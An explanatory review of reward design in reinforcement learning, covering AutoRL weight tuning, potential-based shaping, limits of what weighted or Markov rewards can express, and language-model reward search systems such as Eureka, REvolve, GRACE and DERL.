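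The team then used 107 rewards written by human experts to compare four algorithms: Q-learning, PPO, A2C (an actor-critic method like PPO) and DDQN (a version of Q-learning with a neural network). The correlations between the algorithms' results ranged from −0.08 to 0.25 and were highest for PPO and A2C. A reward that worked well with one algorithm could fail completely with another.

AutoRL's outer loop fits the reward to one learning algorithm by design. This does no harm while the algorithm stays the same, but a reward tuned for SAC may be a poor choice for PPO. Comparisons between algorithms are also unfair if people tuned the benchmark's reward with one of them. Booth and colleagues add that settling the reward before tuning the network, as in the navigation study, may be worse than tuning both together.

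The problem is probably smaller than the low correlations suggest. With only ten agents per reward, chance will reorder rewards of similar quality. Ranking the same rewards twice with the same algorithm would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance, but Booth and colleagues did not report this. They also counted food eaten throughout training, so rewards that led to slow learning scored badly. AutoRL scores only the finished policy, and rankings based on finished policies might agree better.

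Some rewards did work well in other learning settings. At a discount factor of 0.99, the best reward gave 0.5 for any state without hunger and −0.05 for any state with it, whether or not the agent was thirsty. Because every episode lasts 200 steps, this reward is the true objective rescaled and shifted by a constant. In 1,000 new trials, it also did at least as well as the rewards that had ranked first at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the true objective. In the original experiments by Singh and colleagues, the best rewards had also penalised thirst. When an agent can learn directly from the true objective, that objective may be the safest reward to reuse with another algorithm, though this evidence comes from one small grid world.

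### How people choose rewards

In a survey by Booth and colleagues, 22 of 24 practitioners had used trial and error to design their most recent reward. Thirteen had changed a reward because learning levelled off too early, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same approach in research on driving agents. For all eight publications whose authors described their process, the researchers had started with a weighted sum and then adjusted the weights or the terms by hand until the agent drove acceptably.

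Automated reward design follows much the same pattern. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares methods in which language models write rewards as code and revise them after each round of training. Most of these rewards are also weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights, which is probably why extra rounds bring less and less improvement.

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design rewards for the Hungry-Thirsty world. Most were doctoral students, and all had used or studied reinforcement learning. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its hyperparameters, with a bonus for the ten best agents. Every available algorithm could learn directly from the true objective, but 97% of the participants shaped the reward. They tried about four rewards on average.

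The researchers concluded that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess (68%) had overfitted their reward to an algorithm or its settings. Their criterion was lenient. A participant counted if any reward they had tried and rejected beat their final choice by 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode, with any one of three standard algorithms. The test also replaced the participant's own hyperparameters with standard ones. A final reward that was worse with every algorithm would also count as overfitted, so the true share is probably lower.

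The evidence that participants made plain mistakes is stronger. When the food and water were close together, 83% of the final rewards made the right behaviour optimal, compared with only 47% when they were as far apart as possible. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though its ranking of the four states looks sensible.

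A rough calculation shows why. In the smaller grid, the longest route between food and water is nine steps. An agent that stays at the water earns about 0.3 per step. An agent that sets out for the food and is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way earns 2.7 on the walk, about 10 while it eats and −9 on the thirsty walk back. That is 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step, so going to eat is worse than never eating.

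Most participants (83%) chose reward values by judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the learning algorithm optimises the total. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a metric for detecting such errors, which compares a person's preferences between sets of trajectories with the preferences that the reward implies. The metric can mislead if the stated preferences don't match what the person wants.

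AutoRL would catch the drinking agent without such a check, because the agent would score close to zero on the true objective and the search would move on to other weights. A search over weights can correct this kind of mistake, since the participant's four inputs produce an agent that eats when they are given the right weights.

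## What a fixed reward template can and cannot express

Better weights could fix the reward that made an agent drink forever, because the reward's four inputs covered everything that mattered in that small world. Templates for harder tasks often leave something out. The Eureka paper, which describes a later system in which a language model writes the reward code, criticises AutoRL for searching only within hand-written templates. Simple algebra shows how much this restriction matters, without training any agents.

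### The return as a weighted sum

Take a template in which each weight θᵢ multiplies a fixed term φᵢ:

R_θ(s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s, a) + … + θₙφₙ(s, a)

The weights stay the same at every step, so the return can be regrouped by weight. Write μᵢ(π) for the discounted total of term i that policy π collects on average:

μᵢ(π) = the expected value of φᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γφᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …

expected return of π = θ₁μ₁(π) + … + θₙμₙ(π) = θ·μ(π)

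For example, a robot's trips might average 100 steps, 0.05 crashes and 0.9 arrivals. Ignoring discounting, weights of −1, −50 and 100 give an average return of −100 − 2.5 + 90 = −12.5. Changing the step weight to −0.2 raises the return to 67.5. The weights set how much each of the three totals counts, and nothing else about the driving affects the return. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) uses the same identity with a separate total for every state.

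Some templates also have a tunable distance, such as the distance at which a clearance penalty begins. Each value of that distance gives a different set of terms, and the identity holds for each set separately.

### Behaviour that no weights can separate

If two policies have the same total for every reward term, they have the same return under every setting of the weights. Suppose two robots drive down a corridor with a filing cabinet on one side and a seated person on the other. One passes half a metre from the cabinet, the other passes half a metre from the person, and their trips otherwise mirror each other. The clearance term measures the distance to the nearest obstacle of any kind, so the robots have equal totals on all six terms of the point-to-point template. No weights can favour the robot that keeps away from the person unless someone adds a term for distance to people.

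A missing term does less harm when an existing term is correlated with what it would have measured. Without a separate term for distance to people, a larger clearance weight would still keep the robot away from them, as well as from furniture, though it might also make the robot avoid narrow corridors. Similarly, tuning apparently stopped the path-following robot from twirling without any term for turning, because twirling also added steps and crashes.

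The totals are averages, so they also hide variation between trips. A robot that always takes 100 steps has the same undiscounted step total as one that takes 50 or 150 with equal probability. The outer loop can still select the steadier robot if its score penalises variation, as one of the scores used by Dierkes and colleagues did. But it can only choose among the robots that training produces, and the reward does not favour steadiness in any of them.

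A search over weights can remove a term by setting its weight near zero, but it cannot add one. Chiang and colleagues report a reward for the point-to-point task with a collision weight of −0.120 and a step weight of −0.446, so the penalty for a crash is about a quarter of the penalty for a single step. If a crash ends the trip, the robot's main loss is probably the 16 points it would have earned by arriving.

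A designer who is unsure which reward terms matter could write thirty and let the search discard the useless ones. With five possible values per weight, six terms give 15,625 combinations and thirty give about 10²¹. An optimiser tries only a tiny fraction of these, but it generally needs more trials when there are more weights. The search also cannot add a missing term, so the thirty must include the one that matters.

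### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A template with six weights therefore has only five ratios that affect which policy is best.

Soft actor-critic is an exception because it adds an exploration bonus to the return, equal to α times a measure of the policy's randomness. Suppose one policy has a return of 10 and a randomness of 2, and another has a return of 9 and a randomness of 5. With α = 0.5, the second policy is better, by 11.5 to 11. Doubling the reward weights makes the first better, by 21 to 20.5. Halving α instead would also reverse the ranking.

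Barto and colleagues write that one can always add a constant to a reward function without changing the optimal behaviour. This is true in their box-opening world, where there are no separate episodes and every policy receives the same constant at every step. But the navigation robot's trips end when it arrives, so adding a constant can change its optimal behaviour. The constant is the step term in this case, and a large enough positive one makes it worth delaying arrival.

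Changing a reward can greatly affect learning even if the optimal policy stays the same. In the box-opening experiment, the simplest rewards gave a positive value for having just eaten and zero for being hungry. Others had the same form but could give a small negative value for hunger, such as −0.005. Both make the same behaviour optimal, but the best reward with a negative value did far better than the best one with zero. Barto and colleagues suggest that the negative value encourages exploration. The agent's estimates of future reward start near zero, so whatever it tries while hungry turns out worse than expected, and it moves on to actions it has not tried.

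### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell described a much larger family of harmless changes in 1999. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, summarises their method. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra reward equal to the discounted change in potential:

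F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted extra rewards cancel in pairs:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

The remaining term depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't control, so shaping adds the same amount to every policy's return. If episodes can end, the potential must be zero in every terminal state. Otherwise, the final potential would remain in the sum and could favour one ending over another.

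*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides about the 1999 paper, gives an example with four positions in a row and a goal beyond the last. The agent loses 1 point for every move between positions and earns 100 for moving into the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forwards now earns 2 points and a move back still loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point from each round trip between two positions. Without discounting, it does best by repeating the round trip forever and never reaching the goal. If the designer instead rewards the change in a potential that rises by 3 at each position, a move forwards earns 2 points but a move back loses 4, so the agent loses 2 points on a round trip, as it did before the shaping.

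Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, as Klassen recounts. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

AutoRL's navigation templates have no such guarantee. The goal-distance and clearance terms reward the robot at every step for where it is, whereas a potential-based term rewards it only for a change, so the two-wheeled robot's tuned reward could make standing still in an open room more rewarding than arriving. If the distance term were potential-based, an 8-metre approach would add 8 points before discounting, regardless of route or duration, and no weight on the term could make waiting worthwhile. Francis and colleagues' progress term for their car-like robot is close to potential-based because it rewards metres gained.

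Not every reward term should be potential-based. A potential-based term can help the agent learn but cannot change which way of driving is best, which is what a designer who penalises turning wants to do.

Wiewiora proves that, for Q-learning and similar methods, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to the agent's initial estimates of future reward. Shaping therefore gives the agent a head start whose quality depends on the potential. In tasks where the agent must find a goal, initial estimates that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. To choose a good potential, a designer must estimate the future reward from each state, which takes some knowledge of the task.

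*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* tests potential-based shaping on a simulated MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. It compares ordinary and potential-based forms of three common shaping terms, for upright posture, body height and leg position, in training the robot to run. The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but they worked over a much wider range of weights. A template built from such terms would probably need less tuning by AutoRL.

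Jeon and colleagues also gave up the exact guarantee by setting γ to 1 in the shaping formula only, because the discount factor there made training unstable. The instability may arise because the immediate reward can encourage the wrong move, even though the sum over the whole run still cancels. For example, if the potential is minus the distance to the goal and γ is 0.995, a robot 8 metres away that moves 2 centimetres further away earns 8 − 0.995 × 8.02 = 0.02 points. Setting γ to 1 removes this effect.

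Potential-based shaping is only one way to change a reward while preserving the optimal policies. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the full set of such changes.

### Compromises that are never optimal

A template can contain every relevant term and still be unable to make the desired behaviour optimal. Imagine a cleaning robot whose reward has two terms, the area cleaned in the kitchen and the area cleaned in the hall. It can clean 10 square metres of the kitchen, 10 of the hall, or 4 of each, because travelling between them takes time.

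| Kitchen weight | Hall weight | Return, kitchen only | Return, hall only | Return, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If the weights are non-negative and not both zero, cleaning both rooms never scores highest. Spending all the time in the room with the larger weight scores 10 times that weight. Cleaning both scores 4 times the sum of the weights, which is at most 8 times the larger one. With equal weights, cleaning both would score highest only if the robot cleaned more than 5 square metres in each room. Negative weights do not help either. At −1 each, cleaning both rooms scores −8 and cleaning one scores −10, but doing nothing scores 0.

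If the owner wants both rooms clean, a sensible true objective is the area cleaned in whichever room was cleaned less. The three policies then score 0, 0 and 4. AutoRL's outer loop would rank the compromise first, but no agent that learned to maximise its reward perfectly would choose it. The search could still find the compromise if an agent settled on it through imperfect learning.

Changing the form of the reward solves the problem. If the reward for each room is the square root of the area cleaned, each further square metre adds less than the last, so one clean room scores 3.2 and two partly clean rooms together score 4. Tuning the weights cannot introduce the square root, though a designer could include an adjustable exponent in the template.

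### When every candidate scores zero

The search also works only if agents' scores on the true objective differ. If every agent scores zero, the optimiser cannot rank the reward settings, and further trials are guesses until one succeeds. The table shows how likely this is to take too long, assuming each trial succeeds independently.

| Share of settings that succeed at all | Chance that 100 random trials all fail | Chance that 1,000 all fail |
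|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

With AutoRL's usual budget, it is a minor problem if only 1% of the possible weight settings succeed, but a serious one if only 0.1% do. This share depends largely on the template. Sensible terms and narrow ranges make it high, while a missing term can make it zero, in which case no budget is enough. If every trial fails, the designer cannot tell from the scores whether the right weights are rare or do not exist. Even after 1,000 failures, the 95% upper limit on the share is just under 0.3%.

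A graded objective or a few easy tasks reduce this risk, as in the MuJoCo and navigation studies.

### Templates with a weight for everything

A defender of weight tuning can reply that all these limits come from small templates. If a template has one term for each combination of state and action, equal to 1 when that combination occurs and 0 otherwise, its weights can reproduce any reward that depends only on the current state and action. On this view, weight tuning could build a reward from scratch, and the only obstacles are the number of weights and the computation each trial requires.

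A table with a separate weight for every combination of state and action can in principle express any reward that depends on them, and on a small grid it is nearly practical. Barto and colleagues' box-opening world has 36 squares and 6 actions, so position and action alone require 216 weights. The state also includes the agent's hunger and the condition of the two boxes, which the researchers reduced to seven combinations, so a fuller table requires 1,512 weights. To keep the search tractable, they left location and action out of the reward, and they still evaluated 54,000 settings of the remaining seven weights. At the same resolution, a table that also included location would have about 10¹⁷⁰ settings. A guided search needs far fewer trials than that, but changing each of the 1,512 weights once, one at a time, would still take 1,512 trials.

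The Humanoid has too many dimensions for a table. Faust and colleagues list 376 for its state and 17 for its actions. Dividing each state dimension into only two ranges, high and low, gives 2³⁷⁶, or about 10¹¹³, combinations before counting actions.

A neural network is far more compact than a table of rewards because it can give similar situations similar rewards without storing a number for each. A small network that takes all 393 inputs, has one hidden layer of 64 units and outputs a reward needs 25,281 weights. AutoRL tuned four parameters for the Humanoid. Running one trial per network weight would take 25 times AutoRL's maximum number of trials, and more than 50 billion simulated steps even with the shorter of the two training runs. A search might succeed with fewer trials, since it doesn't need the ideal value of every weight. But each trial trains a whole agent and returns a single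 noisy score, which is very little information for setting thousands of weights.

Researchers do train neural networks as reward functions, but usually with a different source of information. Abel and colleagues cite several approaches that infer a reward from observed behaviour or from comparisons. In one of these, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. They trained a network to give the preferred clip the higher total reward, using this formula for the probability that a person prefers clip A:

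P(A preferred to B) = exp(total reward of A) / [exp(total reward of A) + exp(total reward of B)]

If the network gives clip A a total reward of 3 and clip B a total of 2, it predicts a 73% probability that the person prefers A. If the person prefers B, training uses calculus to work out how to change every weight in the network to make that answer more likely. One comparison therefore adjusts thousands of weights quickly, whereas AutoRL has to train another agent before it learns anything. This method needs no hand-written reward terms, but people have to judge clips, and the agent can exploit any mistakes the network makes about their preferences.

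Weight tuning can build a reward from scratch if the template is large enough. AutoRL's searches covered only between three and about ten numbers, so it is fair to say that AutoRL could not do this.

### Tasks that need memory

Even a table with a weight for every state and action cannot express every task. Such a reward is Markov, meaning it depends on the current state and action but not on what happened before. Abel and colleagues defined a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a preference order over policies, or a preference order over runs, and for each definition they found tasks that no Markov reward can express.

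If the state contains only the agent's position, a reward function cannot express the task of always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A step north would have to be good for an agent that always goes north and bad for one that otherwise goes east, but the reward for that step cannot depend on which agent took it.

A smaller example has two states, which the agent visits equally often, and two actions, A and B. The task is to use a different action in each state, so the policies AB and BA are acceptable, while AA and BB are not. The return is one number for the action in the first state plus another for the action in the second. Together, AB and BA use each action once in each state, and so do AA and BB, so the two pairs have the same total return. If AB and BA both have the highest possible return, AA and BB must have it too.

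A reward that can depend on past events avoids this problem. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that a reward machine, which keeps track of earlier events, can express this preference for AB and BA over AA and BB. Designers can also store the history in the state. Chiang and colleagues' path-following reward measures the distance to the first waypoint the robot has not yet reached, so the environment must record which waypoints the robot has passed. A person built that record into the template, and no choice of weights in a reward based only on position and speed could have replaced it.

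Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly all the conditions they tested. For each condition, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These tasks were random, and the ones people care about may be easier to express. The test was also strict, since it usually required every acceptable policy to be exactly optimal. Some sets become expressible if the acceptable policies only have to beat all the others. In the two-action example, a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B ranks AA, AB and BA above BB, although no reward can make exactly those three equally good.

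Abel and colleagues also proved that a computer can efficiently find a suitable reward for a finite environment, or show that none exists. Their algorithm calculates how often each policy visits each state, then uses linear programming to look for rewards that rank the acceptable policies above the others. A designer could adapt this to check a template before a compute-intensive search. Given the term totals for a few example trips and a preferred order for those trips, a linear program would show whether any weights produce that order. For the cleaning robot's three totals, it would show that no non-negative weights favour cleaning both rooms.

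Another of their theorems shows that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward expresses it in all of them. AutoRL tuned its navigation rewards on one office floor and tested the finished policies elsewhere. If someone retrained agents in new buildings, the same reward might no longer make the right behaviour optimal. All these results are about optimal policies in finite environments and leave out learning, which seems to be the source of much of AutoRL's benefit.

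### What a person still supplies

AutoRL draws the weights for its first trials at random (100 trials in the Google studies), so it does not need hand-tuned weights to start from. People still have to write by hand the template and the objective used to score the agents.

| Human input | Example from the navigation studies | What the search can do |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | a penalty for turning | reduce the weight towards zero, but not add a term |
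| Form | straight-line distance to the goal | change only what the designer leaves adjustable |
| Thresholds | the distance at which the clearance penalty begins | choose a value if the designer leaves it open (it chose 0.53 metres) |
| Signs | a collision can only lose points | nothing, if the range excludes the other sign |
| Ranges | −100 to 0 for the collision weight | choose a value inside the range |
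| True objective | reaching the goal | select agents that score well on it |

People also choose the learning algorithm, the training environment and the length of training, all of which affect which reward performs best. They decide which parameters the search tunes, such as the waypoint spacing and radius in path following.

These inputs differ in how hard they are to provide. A rough range is easier to guess than an exact weight, especially if the task already has a standard reward. Choosing the terms requires knowing what could go wrong, such as the robot spinning on the spot, which designers often learn by watching an agent fail. The true objective is usually the shortest input, but a mistake in it may be the most damaging, because the search compares up to 1,000 agents and keeps the one that benefits most from the mistake.

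## Experiments that search over the form of the reward

With a fixed template, people choose the reward's terms and the search only sets the numerical parameters. Other researchers have let the search change the terms and how they combine, first on small grids and later, with language models writing the code, on simulated robots. The rewards found this way often outperform rewards written by experts. It is harder to tell whether changing the form was necessary, because hardly any of the experiments included a well-tuned template for comparison.

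### From tables of numbers to evolved programs

Singh and colleagues ran a search that falls between the two approaches. In the Hungry-Thirsty gridworld, their reward had one number for each combination of hunger and thirst, so the search set only numbers but could produce any form that these two inputs allow. In the best reward, thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04 but raised a non-hungry agent's reward from 0.5 to 1.0. A weighted sum of one hunger term and one thirst term can't represent this, because thirst would always change the total by the same amount. The difference probably had little effect here, since the agent was nearly always hungry.

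In the same experiment, agents did very poorly when the reward was a positive number for not being hungry and zero otherwise. They did better when the search could freely choose the rewards for being hungry and for not being hungry, and better still when the reward could also depend on thirst.

In one version of the box-opening experiment, food appeared only in the second half of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best reward gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so agents practised opening boxes before there was anything to eat. They collected food at a nearly constant rate from the moment it appeared, while agents with the best purely fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes contained food. As with thirst, this result depended on the researchers' choice of inputs.

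Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as inputs are added. Niekum (2010), in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, used genetic programming instead, which evolves programs rather than lists of numbers. His system, PushGP, runs programs on a stack: each instruction takes its arguments from the top of a pile of values and puts its result back. Here is an invented example, in which hungry and thirsty are each 1 or 0:

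hungry thirsty × −0.04 × hungry −0.01 × +

The program multiplies the two inputs, hunger and thirst, scales the product by −0.04 and adds −0.01 for hunger. It returns −0.05 for an agent that is hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for one that is only hungry, the same values as Singh and colleagues' best reward. Nobody had to write the product as a term in advance. A mutation might change the first × to +, insert another input or delete an instruction. Niekum trained agents on each evolved reward in grids with different food and water locations, and scored the reward by how much the agents ate.

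With the same two inputs, the evolved reward beat the best one from the exhaustive search. The exhaustive search covered every form, so the gain must have come from finer numerical values, which is also Niekum's explanation. When he added the agent's position as an input, the final reward was slightly better still, although the larger search lagged for about ten generations. Adding two or four inputs of pure noise slowed the search relatively little, which suggests that a designer can lean towards offering too many inputs rather than too few.

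Niekum, Barto and Spector (2010), in *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search*, added the evolved program's output to the usual task reward. They tested this on a grid of 36 squares with 12 possible arrangements of food and water. In his genetic programming bibliography, William Langdon describes the improvement as statistically significant but apparently slight when the environment stayed the same. It was larger when the environment changed or the agents had short lives, presumably because fast learning matters more then.

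### Eureka

Random changes to a program usually make it worse, and testing each one on a simulated robot takes a full training run. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the random changes with revisions by OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

1. GPT-4 receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code without its reward function. The code shows which variables a reward can use.
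2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions in Python.
3. The system trains an agent on each one and scores it on a task metric, which is the true objective.
4. The system summarises how the score and each component of the best reward changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives this summary with the best reward and writes 16 revised versions.

Each search lasts five rounds, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so one task could take up to 400 training runs. That is fewer than AutoRL's 1,000, and each run was much faster on Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs on graphics processors.

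Ma and colleagues illustrate the revisions with a reward for a robot hand that turns an object to a target orientation. One revision raises a parameter from 20 to 30 to change how sharply the rotation term responds to error. AutoRL could make this change if a designer left the parameter tunable. Another revision replaces the distance d from the nearest fingertip to the object with exp(−10d), which is 1 at contact and 0.37 at a distance of 0.1. As printed, the original reward adds the distance itself, so the hand would earn more reward by keeping its fingers away from the object. A search over positive weights could have shrunk this term but not reversed its sign.

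The third revision adds a penalty for fast rotation, but its formula looks wrong because the penalty shrinks as the object spins faster. Above a threshold speed of 0.5, the penalty is 0.2 × exp(−5 × (speed − 0.5)), which is almost 0.2 just above the threshold and 0.016 at twice the threshold. Reward code is easier to inspect than a neural network, but a search that selects only on task score can keep an odd term like this one as long as the agent does well.

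Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of robot, comparing its rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. They report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it matches the 24 of 29 tasks on which they describe Eureka as better than or on a par with the human reward (all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed manipulation tasks).

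The comparison is careful in some respects. Ma and colleagues trained five new agents on each final reward, so a lucky run during the search did not inflate the result. They also used learning hyperparameters that others had tuned for the human rewards, which should have favoured those rewards. But Eureka had hundreds of attempts at each task, and the human rewards had no similar search.

In a further test, two rounds of 16 rewards did better than 32 first drafts, so revising rewards helped more than sampling more of them. In another, GPT-4 was given only the task score, without the component values, and the average normalised score on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6%. AutoRL's optimisers also receive only the final score, so they lack information that evidently helps.

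People still had to supply the task metric, and sometimes a training curriculum or feedback as well. To make a simulated hand spin a pen, Ma and colleagues first trained it to turn the pen to random orientations and then to follow a spinning pattern. Agents that skipped either stage could not complete a single cycle. In another test, a person watched a Humanoid run and described what to improve. Most of the 20 people who compared the resulting gait with the original preferred the new one, although it was slightly slower, which suggests that the speed metric had left out something they cared about.

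### Eureka's evidence on templates

Ma and colleagues also tested L2R (Language to Rewards), an earlier system that does use templates. One language model fills in a written description of the desired motion, and another turns it into code that sets the parameters of ready-made reward functions. Ma and colleagues built these functions from the components of the human rewards wherever they could. L2R did about as well as the other methods on simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, but much worse on high-dimensional ones. It did worse than even Eureka's first round, when both had tried the same number of rewards.

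Ma and colleagues attribute L2R's results to its lack of expressivity. However, the human rewards used many of the same components and apparently did better than L2R on the hard tasks. Better rewards could therefore be built from those components, so at least part of the problem was L2R's choice of parameters. L2R's language model set these without any training results, whereas AutoRL would have used up to 1,000 trials to tune them. The experiment is weak evidence against searching for a template's parameters, although it is good evidence against guessing them.

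In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first round with the human reward, which GPT-4 then revised. They chose several manipulation tasks on which the human rewards ranged from better to worse than Eureka's. On every task, this version beat both the human reward and ordinary Eureka. Ma and colleagues suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at building a reward from them. If so, it makes sense for a person to choose the variables and a machine to do the rest, as in AutoRL. But GPT-4 could change the human rewards' terms, form and weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much reweighting alone would have achieved.

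Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the human ones, which Ma and colleagues take as a sign of novelty. But reweighting the same terms can also produce a weak correlation. If two terms, A and B, are independent and have equal variance, the rewards 10A + B and A + 10B have a correlation of only about 0.2, even though their terms and form are the same.

Ma and colleagues write that earlier evolutionary methods searched "only parameters within provided reward templates", citing Niekum and colleagues and both Google studies. This is true of AutoRL, but Niekum and colleagues evolved whole programs without a template. The set of inputs and instructions they supplied limited their search, as did the small world they tested it in. Eureka's inputs are similarly limited, because its rewards can use only variables that appear in the simulator's code.

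### Scoring rewards without a task metric

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) object in *REvolve* that Eureka's need for a task metric is circular, since a person who can write a good metric could probably write a good reward too. The objection is more convincing for driving, where people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, than for navigation, where success is easy to check but hard to learn from. In their system, people therefore watch pairs of videos and choose the better behaviour, and an Elo rating, as used in chess, turns their choices into scores.

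GPT-4 again writes each reward as a sum of components. It either changes one component of an existing reward or combines components from two. The search runs for seven generations of 16 rewards, spread over 13 sub-populations so that it does not commit too early to one design. In each generation, ten people each judge 20 pairs of videos.

A new group of people then rated the best policies. These are the ratings for driving, where every policy started at 1,500:

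| Driver | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,586 |
| REvolve | 1,575 |
| REvolve with an automatic metric | 1,529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1,499 |
| Eureka with an automatic metric | 1,411 |
| Expert reward | 1,397 |

The expert reward in the last row is close to a tuned template. Hazra and colleagues took its components from established practice and set the weights with an exhaustive grid search. By the usual Elo formula, people would prefer automatic Eureka's driving to the expert reward's about 52% of the time, and REvolve's about 74% of the time. In a new simulated environment, agents trained from scratch on the expert reward lasted an average of 710 steps out of 1,500, compared with 759 for Eureka and 1,146 for REvolve. Free-form code added little by itself here. REvolve's larger advantage came with a different search method and hundreds of human judgements.

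These results are still not a fair test of weight tuning. Hazra and colleagues describe the baseline without saying how many settings the grid search tried, and they ran each method with only two random seeds.

Demonstrations are another substitute for a metric. In *GRACE*, by Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), a language model receives examples of expert behaviour and writes reward functions in Python that should be high in the expert's states and low elsewhere. The search scores each function by how well it separates the two groups of states, without training an agent. After a round of evolution, an agent trains on the best reward function, and examples of the agent's behaviour are added to the negative examples. One task takes about 2,000 calls to the language model.

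Sapora and colleagues tested the method on MuJoCo bodies, including two from the AutoRL study. The table shows average returns, and the GRACE figures are from the better of two language models.

| Training reward | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | 6,239 | 6,455 |
| GRACE | 6,085 | 5,921 |
| GAIL, which learns a neural network from demonstrations | 5,521 | 6,521 |

Without a task description, GRACE recovered rewards nearly as good as the true one on Ant and somewhat worse on Humanoid. But it requires an expert to imitate, which for simulated bodies is usually an agent already trained on a hand-written reward.

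*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models write both the reward and the evaluation measure. The paper reports better policies than Eureka's. However, a misunderstanding of the task could enter both the reward and the measure, in which case nothing in the search would reveal it.

### Free structure with fixed ingredients

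*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called DERL. People write a few scoring functions, called primitives, which stay fixed while a small language model combines them using weights and the four arithmetic operations. The agents are also language models, which carry out household tasks in a text game or solve mathematics problems.

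For the household tasks, g₁ is 1 if the agent succeeds, and g₂, g₃ and g₄ are average scores for its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt. One possible reward is

g₁ + g₂ × (g₃ / 2) − g₄ / 3

A successful attempt with scores of 0.5, 1 and 0 for the three parts earns 1 + 0.25 − 0 = 1.25. Because of the product, good early steps earn more when good middle steps follow, which can't happen with a weighted sum.

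DERL trains the language model that writes its rewards, whereas Eureka leaves its model unchanged. The model proposes a batch of rewards, an agent trains on each, and reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to propose rewards similar to those that produced the best agents. The table gives success rates in the household game ALFWorld.

| Reward | Familiar tasks | Kinds of task not seen in training |
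|---|---|---|
| Success only | 76.6% | 29.7% |
| Equal-weight average of the four primitives | 88.1% | 30.5% |
| RLVMR, a hand-designed process reward | 89.1% | 56.3% |
| DERL, one reward throughout | 91.0% | 65.0% |
| DERL, a new reward for each stage of training | 91.8% | 76.4% |

On familiar tasks, using the primitives with equal weights produced most of the improvement. On new kinds of task, equal weights hardly helped, but DERL's combination of the primitives more than doubled the success rate.

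Cheng and his co-authors also compared three ways of searching the same space of rewards on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with equal search budgets. Agents solved 79.2% of the problems when trained on the best reward from DERL's proposer model, 77.2% when GPT-4o proposed the rewards and 76.5% with random search. A reward based only on the right answer gave 75.8%. DERL's proposer is trained during the search and has half a billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-4o. The gaps are only a few points, but the average quality of the rewards it proposed rose during the search, while GPT-4o's stayed flat. This supports using a search that learns from earlier trials, as AutoRL's optimisers do.

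In one ALFWorld search, Cheng and colleagues sorted the proposed rewards by structure. Early proposals often multiplied several primitives together, so one score near zero brought the whole reward close to zero. These became rare as the search went on, and weighted sums and bounded ratios replaced them. So a search free to use other structures moved largely towards the kind of reward that AutoRL's designers had fixed from the start. This was only one run, and Cheng and colleagues counted sums and ratios together, so we can't tell how many of the later rewards were plain sums.

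DERL can also correct the sign of a primitive. When the researchers reversed one so that it penalised correct formatting, the search gave it a negative weight. Removing any one of the mathematics primitives lowered accuracy by at most 1.3%, but this is limited evidence that DERL is robust to missing primitives, because the check for a right answer always remained.

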